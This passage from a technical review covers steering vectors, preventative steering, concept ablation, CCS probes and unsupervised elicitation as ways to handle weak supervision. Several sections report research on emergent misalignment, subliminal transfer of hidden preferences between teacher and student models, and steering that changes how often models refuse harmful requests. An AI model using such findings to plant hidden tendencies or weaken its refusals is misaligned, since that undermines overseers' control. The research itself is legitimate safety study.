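Suppose the data reward a total of 2 along the direction. If the vector supplies 1.5, the weights learn the remaining 0.5, and the model keeps only that 0.5 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies more than 2, the weights learn to push in the opposite direction. If the vector stays in place after training, the total is 2 whatever the vector's strength during training, because the weights have learned to make up the difference.

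If the bias is trainable and starts at 1.5, the total also ends at 2, because the bias and the other weights together make up the remaining 0.5 and both stay in the model. As with a starting head, the starting value affects the path training takes but not the end point, which the labels determine.

### Preventative steering

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others applied this arithmetic to persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Their method, preventative steering, adds the vector of an unwanted trait while a model trains on data that would teach it the trait, then removes the vector after training.

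*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this works. Its main example is an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vector was the difference between the class means for answers written in an evil persona and answers written in the opposite one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on evil answers for three epochs, adding the vector at every token after layer 20. Another language model then rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

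Plain fine-tuning produced a trait score of about 92. Adding the vector during training at strengths of 1, 2 and 9 lowered it to 63, 33 and 3. A random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector left 98% of the trait in place, so disturbing the activations is not enough to remove the trait.

The measurements fit the arithmetic fairly well. Before training, the loss on the evil answers was lowest when the vector was added at a strength of 0.75. Above that strength, adding more of the vector raised the loss, so the gradient along it pointed away from evil. Training with a strength of 2 should therefore teach the weights to shift activations away from evil, and it did. With the vector removed after training, the model's activations were 7.0 units less evil along the vector than before fine-tuning, while plain fine-tuning made them 5.7 units more evil.

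Yet this model still scored 33, so it must have learned some of the trait in ways that don't show up along the vector. Grant and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning for one epoch while deleting the part of the gradient that lay along the evil vector at every layer. The score fell only from 90.0 to 89.6, so the model still had plenty of other ways to learn the trait.

Results varied by trait and model. With the hallucination vector, Qwen's hallucination score fell only from 99 to 86. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evil score was still 56 after preventative steering.

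The vector can also interfere with learning unrelated to the trait. When Grant and colleagues put all the evil training answers in capital letters, plain fine-tuning produced a model that wrote 99% in capitals. With the evil vector at strength 2, this fell to 51%.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, found that steering can also reduce how much useful knowledge a model learns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off, which also made it hallucinate more. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Adding a hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level, but accuracy reached only 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead gave an accuracy of just 37%. In weak-label training, a similar loss of 14 points could easily cancel out whatever the student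 gained from copying fewer mistakes.

### Side effects on refusals

Chen and Arditi found almost no loss of general knowledge on MMLU, but MMLU doesn't test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this for hallucination and sycophancy vectors in three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. One of their benchmarks, HarmBench, measures how often attempts to get harmful answers succeed. The table gives this rate after fine-tuning on data that teaches the trait, without the vector and with it at a strength of 3.

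| Model | Hallucination data and vector | Sycophancy data and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61% → 22% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72% → 4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91% → 6% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in every model. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently made the models much less likely to refuse, and the vector may mainly have counteracted that.

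The effects of the sycophancy vector depended on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compliance with the unsafe prompts in a second benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, although the HarmBench rate ended at its starting value. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength of a vector changed, so these effects could not be detected from them. Each result comes from a single run, so small changes are hard to interpret, but drops of 39 to 85 points are unlikely to be noise. An experiment on weak labels that measured only accuracy and PGR could miss such side effects.

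### Adding the vector of a wanted concept

Suppose a researcher adds a truthfulness vector during training because they worry that weak labels will make the model less truthful. If they remove the vector afterwards, the model will be left with less truthfulness learned from the correct labels than if they had never added it. At high strengths, the model could also lose truthfulness it already had. Grant and colleagues saw the equivalent with evil when they took a model that had already learned the trait and continued training it on evil answers. The model ended up 61 points less evil when they added an evil vector during this training than when they didn't.

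It makes more sense to add a vector for the supervisor's failings. If the supervisor reads hostility into everything and labels too many emails as complaints, a vector could supply that tendency during training and then be removed. The habit of labelling by angry wording is harder to capture with a constant vector, because its effect differs from email to email. Inoculation prompting may suit such habits better, because a prompt can describe a rule such as "label by tone". This method requests the unwanted trait in the training prompts and leaves the request out later. In the experiments of Grant and colleagues, it brought the evil score down to 32.

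Results from Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this advice. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, they added vectors that pointed towards good answers, removed them after training, and got better models. For each training question, they compared the model's activations on the reference answer with those on its own answer. In the version that generally worked best, they used this difference to rotate the activations slightly towards the reference answer during fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

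| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | With the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school maths | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 42.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, competition maths with answers from a reasoning model | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, coding | 46.1% | 46.5% |

In a single run on school maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using one vector for all questions raised accuracy from 59.1% with plain fine-tuning to 62.9%, nearly as much as using a separate vector for each question (64.1%). Random vectors reduced accuracy to 54.8%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the separate vectors improved accuracy by only 0.2 points on average, apparently because the layer that suited Qwen didn't suit Llama.

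Chen and colleagues argue that the vectors mostly supplied the style and format of the reference answers, leaving the weights to learn what makes an answer correct. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the activations along the shared vector, while fine-tuning with the vector present shifted them almost perpendicular to it. The benefits were also largest when the reference answers came from models that write long chains of reasoning, whose style differs most from the student's. If so, the weights did learn less of what the vector supplied, as in the arithmetic, but most of that was not worth learning. The shared vector was not a direction for correct answers, since adding it to a plainly fine-tuned model at test time lowered accuracy on school maths from 59.1% to 44.4%.

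All of these training answers were reference solutions or had passed an automatic check. With weak labels, the same procedure would produce vectors that point towards the supervisor's answers, right or wrong. A shared vector might usefully absorb the supervisor's style and general biases. Individual vectors would also supply part of each answer, so the weights would learn less from both correct and incorrect labels. It is hard to predict which reduction would be larger.

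### Keeping the vector or training it in

Keeping the vector in place after training avoids a sudden change, but the weights will have adapted to it. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, exploit this. They wanted to steer Llama-2-chat-7B towards refusing harmful requests without making it worse at ordinary ones. Their method, KL-then-steer, adds steering vectors while training on harmless requests and minimizes

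$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\ \|\ p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big],$$

the divergence between the steered model's predictions and those of the original, unsteered model. The weights thus learn to cancel the vectors' effects on harmless requests. On attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, which are unlike the training requests, steering still works. Their best version cut the success rate of such attempts by 44%, while its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by only 1.5%.

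If a vector is kept in place during weak-label training, the weights would probably also learn to cancel it where it disagrees with the weak labels, at least on emails like those in the training set. The vector might still affect the model's behavior on unfamiliar emails, which would help if people could label only easy cases, but nobody has measured this.

If the aim is for the weights to learn more of a concept, a loss term is a more direct tool than an added vector. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-13b-chat with an ordinary loss on its answers plus the term

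$$0.5\times\frac{1-\cos(h,\,v)}{2},$$

where *v* is an honesty vector and *h* is the model's activation at one of seven middle layers. Nothing is added to the activations, so the weights have to produce the whole shift themselves, and they keep it.

Ackerman trained the model on simple true-or-false statements and then asked it 20 open-ended questions about morally ambiguous situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the tuned model's answer more honest than the original model's in 65% of cases and less honest in 15%. For a model trained on the same statements without the extra term, both figures were 30%. The tests were small, and the advantage over steering the original model at test time was not statistically significant. Too much tuning produced gibberish.

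With weak labels, such a loss term would oppose the supervisor's influence throughout training. However, it pulls all activations the same way. This suits honesty but not sorting emails, because a term for the complaint direction would reward the model for representing every email as a complaint.

### Projecting a direction out

For classification, removing an unwanted feature is more promising than shifting it. Let the columns of *V* be the unwanted directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. Projecting them out replaces *h* with

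$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - VV^\top.$$

In the backward pass, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is multiplied by the same matrix:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = P\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'}.$$

When directions are removed at some point in the model during training, later layers can't read anything from them at that point, and training doesn't push earlier layers to write anything there.

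kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, built a full method around this step. They first look for directions that the unwanted solution might use. One source is the principal components of the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions of which only a few are active at a time. A researcher reads the texts that score highest on each direction and picks out those that stand for an unwanted concept. The team then fine-tunes the original model with these directions projected out. Afterwards, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

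In two of the tasks, an unintended cue fits the training labels perfectly. In one, the model has to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training always matches the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned. In the other, the model gets two questions at once, each with its own answer options, and has to learn to ignore one of them, but in training both lead to the same choice. In the test data the cue points to the wrong answer, so a model that learned to follow it scores close to zero, as happened with ordinary fine-tuning on the pronoun task and on most pairs of questions. Projecting out the unwanted directions raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

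The method didn't always work. In an earlier version of the research, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) eliminated the gender cue but succeeded on only 10 of 16 pairs of questions. One failure in the later work was in distinguishing a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the team struggled to find separate directions for such similar concepts.

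Their third task used code with security holes. Models trained to write such code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. The team projected out directions related to crime, violence and secrets during this training. The rate of misaligned answers fell 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and the models still learned to write insecure code. Directions the researchers chose by reading examples worked better than random ones.

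In all three tasks, the intended solution fit the training labels as well as the unwanted one did, but the shortcut may fit weak labels better. In the example with content and wording, when the supervisor is right in only 40% of conflicting emails, a student with both features ends up following the wording and is 50% accurate. If we project out the wording feature during training, only the content is left to predict the labels. The content agrees with the labels 67.5% of the time, so the student learns to follow it and becomes 100% accurate. This gain doesn't wear off after 75 steps, as the advantage of a good starting head did. It also survives when the wording feature returns after training, because the head's weight on that feature received no gradient and stayed at its starting value of zero.

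The example assumes that the projection removes every trace of anger. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they remove may be "leaky", so that the model can still learn the unwanted concept another way. Suppose exclamation marks match the tone of an email 90% of the time and are otherwise unrelated to whether it is a complaint. With the anger feature gone, the student can use exclamation marks instead. When they conflict with the content, the weak label follows the content only 45.5% of the time, so the student learns to follow the exclamation marks and its accuracy drops back to 50%. Any substitute that matches anger more than about 82% of the time has this effect. Grant and colleagues found that models learned evil almost as well with one direction deleted from the gradient. This suggests that such substitutes are common, although projection also removes the direction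 from the activations and can cover several directions at once.

Someone also has to recognize which directions are unwanted. Angry wording is easy to recognize, but when a supervisor is weak because the task is too hard for it, people may not know what its mistakes have in common, or may make the same mistakes themselves. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that a model prevented from learning one unwanted solution may learn another.

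### Fine-tuning as a learned steering vector

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes produces a vector, which is one reason to think a vector could be a good starting point. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with LoRA at a single layer to choose risky options, or to predict distances from a city known only by a code name. The trained layer's additions to the activations lay along one direction at nearly every token, whether or not the token was related to the task. When they discarded the LoRA weights and trained a single vector instead, it generalized about as well or better. In the city task, for example, the model with the vector could answer other questions about the city.

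Training only added vectors can also produce much of the improvement that reinforcement learning achieves. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and trained one added vector per layer, with rewards for correct answers to maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on school maths rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as with full training. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from under 1% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for full training, though some of the gain probably came from learning to put answers in the required format.

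These results make it plausible to start training from a vector when the model has to adopt one general tendency or concept. They give less support for choosing any particular vector. In the tasks with code names, Wang and colleagues compared the trained vectors with an obvious candidate, the average activation for the real thing, such as "London", minus the activation for its code name. This difference vector also worked when they added it in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it and, to some extent, to each other. Apparently, many different vectors can work for the same task, so nothing in particular would keep training near its starting vector if the weak labels favoured another.

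Training only a vector could still help, because a single vector per layer has less room than the full weights to store a supervisor's individual mistakes. But a vector that small can learn a simple, consistent bias. Burns and colleagues also got no significant improvement from LoRA, which is a looser restriction of the same kind.

A student model can also pick up a vector by training on a teacher model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied an effect in which a model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those numbers starts to prefer cats too. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a closely aligned one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When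 they instead steered teachers directly with a vector, students learned that vector too, even if it was random.

A weak supervisor is unlikely to pass on hidden tendencies in this way, because the effect depends on teacher and student being versions of the same model, and a weak supervisor is normally a smaller model or a person. The effect was also weaker and less consistent with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, and the cat preference transferred only with LoRA. The student can still learn tendencies that are visible in the labels, such as calling too many emails complaints, directly from those labels.

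The same effect suggests that a vector could also be added to the model that writes the labels. The company could steer a copy of its strong model towards careful judgement, have it label emails, and train an unsteered copy on those labels. The student has no vector supplying part of the shift, so its weights have to learn all of it, which avoids the sign problem of preventative steering. The labels would be better only if the vector made the steered copy more accurate, and steering is often unreliable.

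## Directions that track the wrong concept

Starting a head from a direction, adding the direction to activations or projecting it out only makes sense if the direction represents the concept the researcher intends. When a direction is computed from labelled emails, the labels determine which concept it represents. Searches without labels, such as CCS, use only the structure of the activations, and in several experiments they found directions that represented something other than truth, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt.

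### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies CCS

CCS looks for a direction that assigns confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that this requirement is very weak.

Take the question "Is this email a complaint?" and a probe that only tracks when the email arrived. For morning emails, it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. For all other emails, it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one and are as confident as possible, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero and no probe can do better. As a classifier, though, this probe calls every morning email a complaint. The first theorem covers all such cases. For any feature *h* of the questions that is either 0 or 1, the probe with

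$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1-h$$

has the lowest possible loss and answers every question according to *h*.

The second theorem starts from any probe and any way *g* of sorting the questions into two groups. Wherever the probe's answer differs from *g*, replace both of its probabilities *p* by 1 − *p*. The new probe sorts the questions exactly as *g* does, and its loss is the same as before. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a corrected loss, because the original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Their version of the term is

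$$\min\{p^+,\ p^-,\ 1-p^+,\ 1-p^-\}^2.$$

If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. After the change the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is still 0.02.

A low CCS loss is therefore no evidence that a probe tracks truth. But the theorems prove only that the other probes exist, not that training would find them or that a linear probe on real activations could express them. A linear probe can track arrival times on new emails only if the activations contain that information. On the training emails, requiring the probe to be linear rules out little, since activations usually have more dimensions than there are pairs.

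The low-loss probe that the search finds depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the most prominent features in the model's activations. Truth could be one of those features, but Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect it, so they ran experiments.

### Random words and a character's opinion

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews. They added an irrelevant word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, and ran CCS, principal components and a clustering method on the model's activations. Without the added words, all three methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Principal components and clustering sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The results of CCS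 varied with its random starting point, and a substantial number of its 50 runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

CCS can learn to detect the final word of the prompt even though it looks for something that differs between the members of a pair, and both members end in the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive, then Banana", along directions of their own. Suppose that along one such direction the "positive" version of a review lies 3 units beyond the "negative" version if the prompt ends in "Banana", and 1 unit beyond it if the prompt ends in "Shed". CCS normalizes the activations for the "positive" and "negative" versions separately, which subtracts the average gap of 2 units. That leaves a gap of +1 for every "Banana" review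 and −1 for every "Shed" review, which is the kind of contrast that CCS rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction, since no real dataset is likely to contain one so crude. They told the model that Alice is an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With Chinchilla and T5, a single mention of her opinion was enough to cause this. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

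The probes may have detected only whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such a probe would give the same results. Either concept is the wrong one for a starting direction.

In a subtler experiment, the prompt contained worked examples of Alice naming the topics of short texts, but not her view of the text in question. In the examples she answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she always answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given. Principal components and clustering mostly gave the correct topic. Laurito and colleagues tried three other models and could not reproduce the effect on CCS, so it may be specific to certain models.

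Ordinary differences in prompt wording also affect accuracy. On questions that play on common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods were more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for a literal reading of each question. Nobody would know in advance which wording gives the better direction for a new task.

### Removing a distractor

Laurito and colleagues remove these gaps by averaging the two activations in each pair, clustering the averages, and normalizing each cluster separately. In the example, this subtracts the average gap of 3 from the "Banana" reviews and the average gap of 1 from the "Shed" reviews, so CCS has nothing left to find along that direction. The difference between true and false should remain, because each average combines one true and one false version and the clusters therefore shouldn't depend on which version is true.

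They tested this on Mistral-7B with film reviews:

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77% | 77% |
| First principal component | 51% | 68% |
| First principal component with cluster normalization | 81% | 69% |
| Probe fitted to true labels | 94% | 85% |

The distraction changed what the unsupervised methods picked out, but the last row shows that sentiment was still easy to read from the activations with labels.

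Cluster normalization did not make CCS less sensitive to prompt wording. On a dataset of true and false claims, accuracy across three versions of the prompt ranged from 66% to 76% without normalization and from 65% to 76% with it. These prompts had no separate distractor to remove. Canavan and colleagues also found no appreciable gain on a harder distraction, a professor's opinion included in the prompt for maths problems. There, the clustering has to separate the problems by which answer the professor supports, and that difference may stand out much less than a word at the end of a prompt.

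### Stress tests with more realistic cues

The professor example comes from a larger set of tests by Canavan and colleagues in February 2026. They argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are, because truth is the most salient feature in those datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared CCS, principal components, several prompting methods, and their probe fitted to number comparisons.

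In the first group of tests, the model saw a school maths problem and two worked solutions, one of which was correct, and had to judge which was better. Canavan and colleagues added one of three cues, each of which favoured a solution at random:

| Cue | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions a professor's answer, which matches one solution | More than 10 points |
| One solution has altered punctuation, such as extra exclamation marks | Less than 5 points |
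| One solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three cues to the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so their ranking of the cues by salience rests on the same accuracy figures it is meant to explain.

Two other tests used texts with two competing labels. In one, each text was a political statement that was factually right or wrong and leaned left or right. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better, except those from ensembles of principal components. Part of the reason may be that an 8-billion-parameter model can usually tell which side these statements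 come from but lacks the knowledge to tell whether many of them are true.

The other set contained comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one method gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Similarly, a company that asks about complaints could get a direction for rudeness, even if its question is clear.

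The probe fitted to number comparisons showed the same pattern in these two tests, although it was trained on correct labels. Correct labels on easy examples don't determine which concept a direction tracks if several concepts fit those labels equally well.

#### Ensembles and mixtures

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the search more robust. The first was to combine many directions, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. In one version, they added a direction unchanged if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and reversed its sign otherwise. In another, they gave more weight to directions that did well on the number comparisons. A probe that ranked a true comparison above a false one 90% of the time counted about 20 times as much as one that did so 60%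 of the time.

The second idea is to train one probe on two losses: the CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled examples and a supervised loss on the easy, labelled ones. The CCS loss is meant to find directions that are salient in the task itself, and the easy labels to rule out those that track the wrong concept.

Both ideas sometimes beat the simpler methods, but neither worked reliably across the tests. Ensembles of principal components were the only approach that favoured factual correctness over political leaning when that was the goal. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models or test any weak-to-strong method, so their results concern the quality of a starting direction and do not show what would happen if training started from it.

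#### When one class is rare

An unbalanced dataset can make a distractor more prominent without adding anything to the prompts. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the emails are complaints. For those, "Yes" is the true answer, and for the rest it is "No". If true and false answers lie at +1 and −1 along the truth direction, the variance that remains after CCS normalization is proportional to

$$4\pi(1-\pi).$$

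When 5% of the emails are complaints, the variance along the truth direction is 0.19 times what it is when half are. A distractor with a fifth of the variance that truth has in a balanced set could then vary more than truth and come first. If no email is a complaint, normalization removes the truth direction altogether.

In the tests, CCS and principal components did get much worse when all the maths solutions used to fit them were correct. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did at least as well as with a balanced set. The calculation doesn't explain this result, which also surprised Canavan and colleagues.

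Trusted labels helped most in a test on detecting malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the probe fitted to number comparisons ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 75%.

### Trusted examples from the same task

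The best evidence that a direction can follow truth where labels are bad comes from models that researchers trained to be wrong in a predictable way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a simple faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. He judged a review's sentiment by whether it contained any word from a list of positive words, much as the weak supervisor in the email example goes by angry wording.

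Mallen and colleagues then fitted probes to Alice's examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset and applied them to Bob's examples from the hardest quarter. This tested the probes on harder questions and on a model that was about to give a wrong answer. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one. The average score was 53% for a probe fitted to Bob's answers and 87% for one fitted to true labels in Alice's prompts. The table shows how much of that gap each method recovered.

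| Method | Fitted to Alice's easy examples | Fitted to all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe on pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference of class means | 69% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| First principal component of pair differences | 54% | 36% |

A direction from trusted easy examples therefore carried over well to hard ones. This looks more encouraging than the results of Canavan and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups chose different kinds of easy examples. Mallen and colleagues used easy cases of the same task, such as additions with small numbers, whereas Canavan and colleagues used number comparisons to judge worked solutions and political statements. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, also note that training on easy examples doesn't work well in practice when the hard ones are different enough. For the company, blatant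 complaints are a better source of trusted labels than an unrelated set of easy questions.

The last column of the table shows that adding more unlabelled data can make CCS worse. Fitting CCS to every example, including the hard ones with Bob in the prompt, cut the recovered share from 54% to 15%, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose the sign. Mixing prompts for Alice and Bob probably introduced another distractor. Varying the wording of the prompts also hurt CCS. In Mistral 7B, the share it recovered from the easy examples fell from 67% with one phrasing of each question to about zero with a mixture of ten or more, then rose to 52% when each of those prompts ended in the same standard question. The difference of class means recovered at least 74% in all three cases.

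#### Which layer to trust

Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Bob appeared, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked his answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's above-chance performance on familiar examples was within 5% of the best layer's. This is a problem for a classifier head because it reads the last layer.

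Even so, probes fitted to true labels on Bob's examples did almost as well at the last layer as those fitted to true labels on Alice's. Training a model to make systematic errors had not erased the truth from its activations, which fits the finding of Burns and colleagues that a probe on true labels works well after weak-label training. The quirky models had an advantage over an ordinary student model, though, because half of their training examples had correct answers.

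### A preference that no search could find

CCS and principal components are simple methods, and a better search can do much more without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization, which looks for a set of labels instead of a direction. It starts with a handful of randomly labelled examples, usually eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, takes the label the model considers most likely given all the others, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that both count as correct. It keeps the change if it improves the score

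$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

and sometimes even if it doesn't, so that the search can escape from dead ends. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms. A high score means that the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can work out from the examples.

Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the resulting labels were about as accurate as those fine-tuned on true labels. They scored 91% against 92% on questions about common misconceptions, and 77% against 78% on checking maths solutions. CCS scored 63% and 67% on the same tasks.

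Wen and colleagues built a dataset of paired poems to show where internal coherence maximization fails. In each pair, the poem that mentioned the sun counted as better. The model had to pick the better poem without being told about this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

A 70-billion-parameter language model can surely represent whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing led it to connect this with quality. A concept can thus be easy to read from the activations without being salient as the answer to a particular question. Labels supply that connection. A student could learn the rule from the labels of someone who knew it but mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random, whereas no number of unlabelled poems would be enough.

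The same research tested how well the search works from bad initial labels. When it started with a few labels that were all wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task dropped only moderately, because later steps corrected them. But when every example was labeled at the outset, either at random or by asking the model, the search often got stuck with poor labels. Nothing outside the model corrects the labels, so if enough of them are wrong, they can reinforce each other.

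### When weak labels would repair the start

Weak labels come from outside the model, so they might correct a bad direction. Nobody appears to have tested this by starting a student from a direction known to be wrong and training it on weak labels, so the answer has to be inferred from simple models and related experiments.

The student that weighs an email's content *t* against its wording *s* can be given a third feature *r* that is unrelated to either, like "Banana" and "Shed". Its head starts with a weight of 2 on *r* and zero on the others, and the learning rate is 0.1 as before. Because the labels agree with *r* only half the time, training steadily removes that weight. If the supervisor is right in 60% of the emails where content and wording conflict, the bad start slows training but does no lasting damage. Accuracy starts at 50%, rises to 75% after about 30 steps and reaches 100%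 after about 85.

If the supervisor is right in only 40% of the conflicts, the labels still remove *r*, but the student ends up following the wording, as it would have from any other starting point.

So the labels can correct a direction only to the extent that they contradict it. The agreement rate that helps to choose a direction's sign also measures this:

| Direction tracks | Agreement if the supervisor is right in 60% of conflicts | Agreement if it is right in 40% |
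|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Anger | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| An unrelated word | 50% | 50% |

Low agreement exposes the unrelated word in both cases. With the worse labels, though, the direction that agrees best is the supervisor's shortcut.

Even if the weak labels have no systematic errors, a direction that tracks anger instead of the intended concept can persist through training if content and wording never conflict in the training emails, because the labels then never contradict it. If training updates the whole network, a wrong head may also change the features in ways that remain after the head is corrected.

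The closest experiment uses images. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied supervisors whose training data contained a misleading cue. In one dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the original training images. The other 5%, such as images of a waterbird on land, correspond to emails whose content and wording conflict.

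Their theory, which covers regression on fixed features, gives a simple result when the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. Let $m_{\text{sup}}$, $m_{\text{stu}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ be the share of conflicting images in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. The extra errors due to the background are then

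$$\text{supervisor: } C\,(m_{\text{test}} - m_{\text{sup}})^2, \qquad \text{student: } C\,(m_{\text{stu}} - m_{\text{sup}})^2,$$

where *C* depends on how strongly the background affects the supervisor's features. With 5% conflicting images in both training sets, the student's extra error is zero. If half of the student's images are conflicting, as in a balanced test set, its error is as large as the supervisor's. Balancing the student's data makes things worse, because it adds images that the supervisor has hardly seen and labels badly.

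Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real image classifiers on four datasets. More conflicting images in the student's training set increased its lead over a supervisor trained on balanced data but reduced its lead over one trained on skewed data. Examples that contradict a wrong concept are therefore useful only if the supervisor labels them well enough. This result supports the reasoning about repair but does not test it, because the students trained only a head on frozen features and did not start from a chosen direction.

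As a remedy, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using the loss that TURN uses for noisy labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With biased supervisors, it apparently helped partly by leaving out many of the conflicting images. Leaving them out limits the harm from bad labels but also discards the cases that could have revealed a wrong direction.

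#### Directions for what people believe

A direction that tracks what people believe may be the hardest to repair. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, has argued that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

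Human labels could rule out many of these candidates, since the labels will often contradict the beliefs of a particular sect or celebrity, but they can't rule out the beliefs of the people who wrote them. If those people are right 80% of the time, a direction for truth agrees with only 80% of the labels, while a direction for their beliefs agrees with all of them. More labels from the same people would make the wrong direction look even better. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need questions that people usually get wrong but whose answers have been established by other means, such as questions about common misconceptions or about events that people forecast and whose outcomes are now known.

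## Directions that detect a concept but do not control it

A direction can separate complaints from other emails almost perfectly, yet adding that direction to a model's activations may not make the model treat an email as a complaint. In several recent experiments, directions that detected a concept well were weak steering vectors, and some had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Why detection and control come apart

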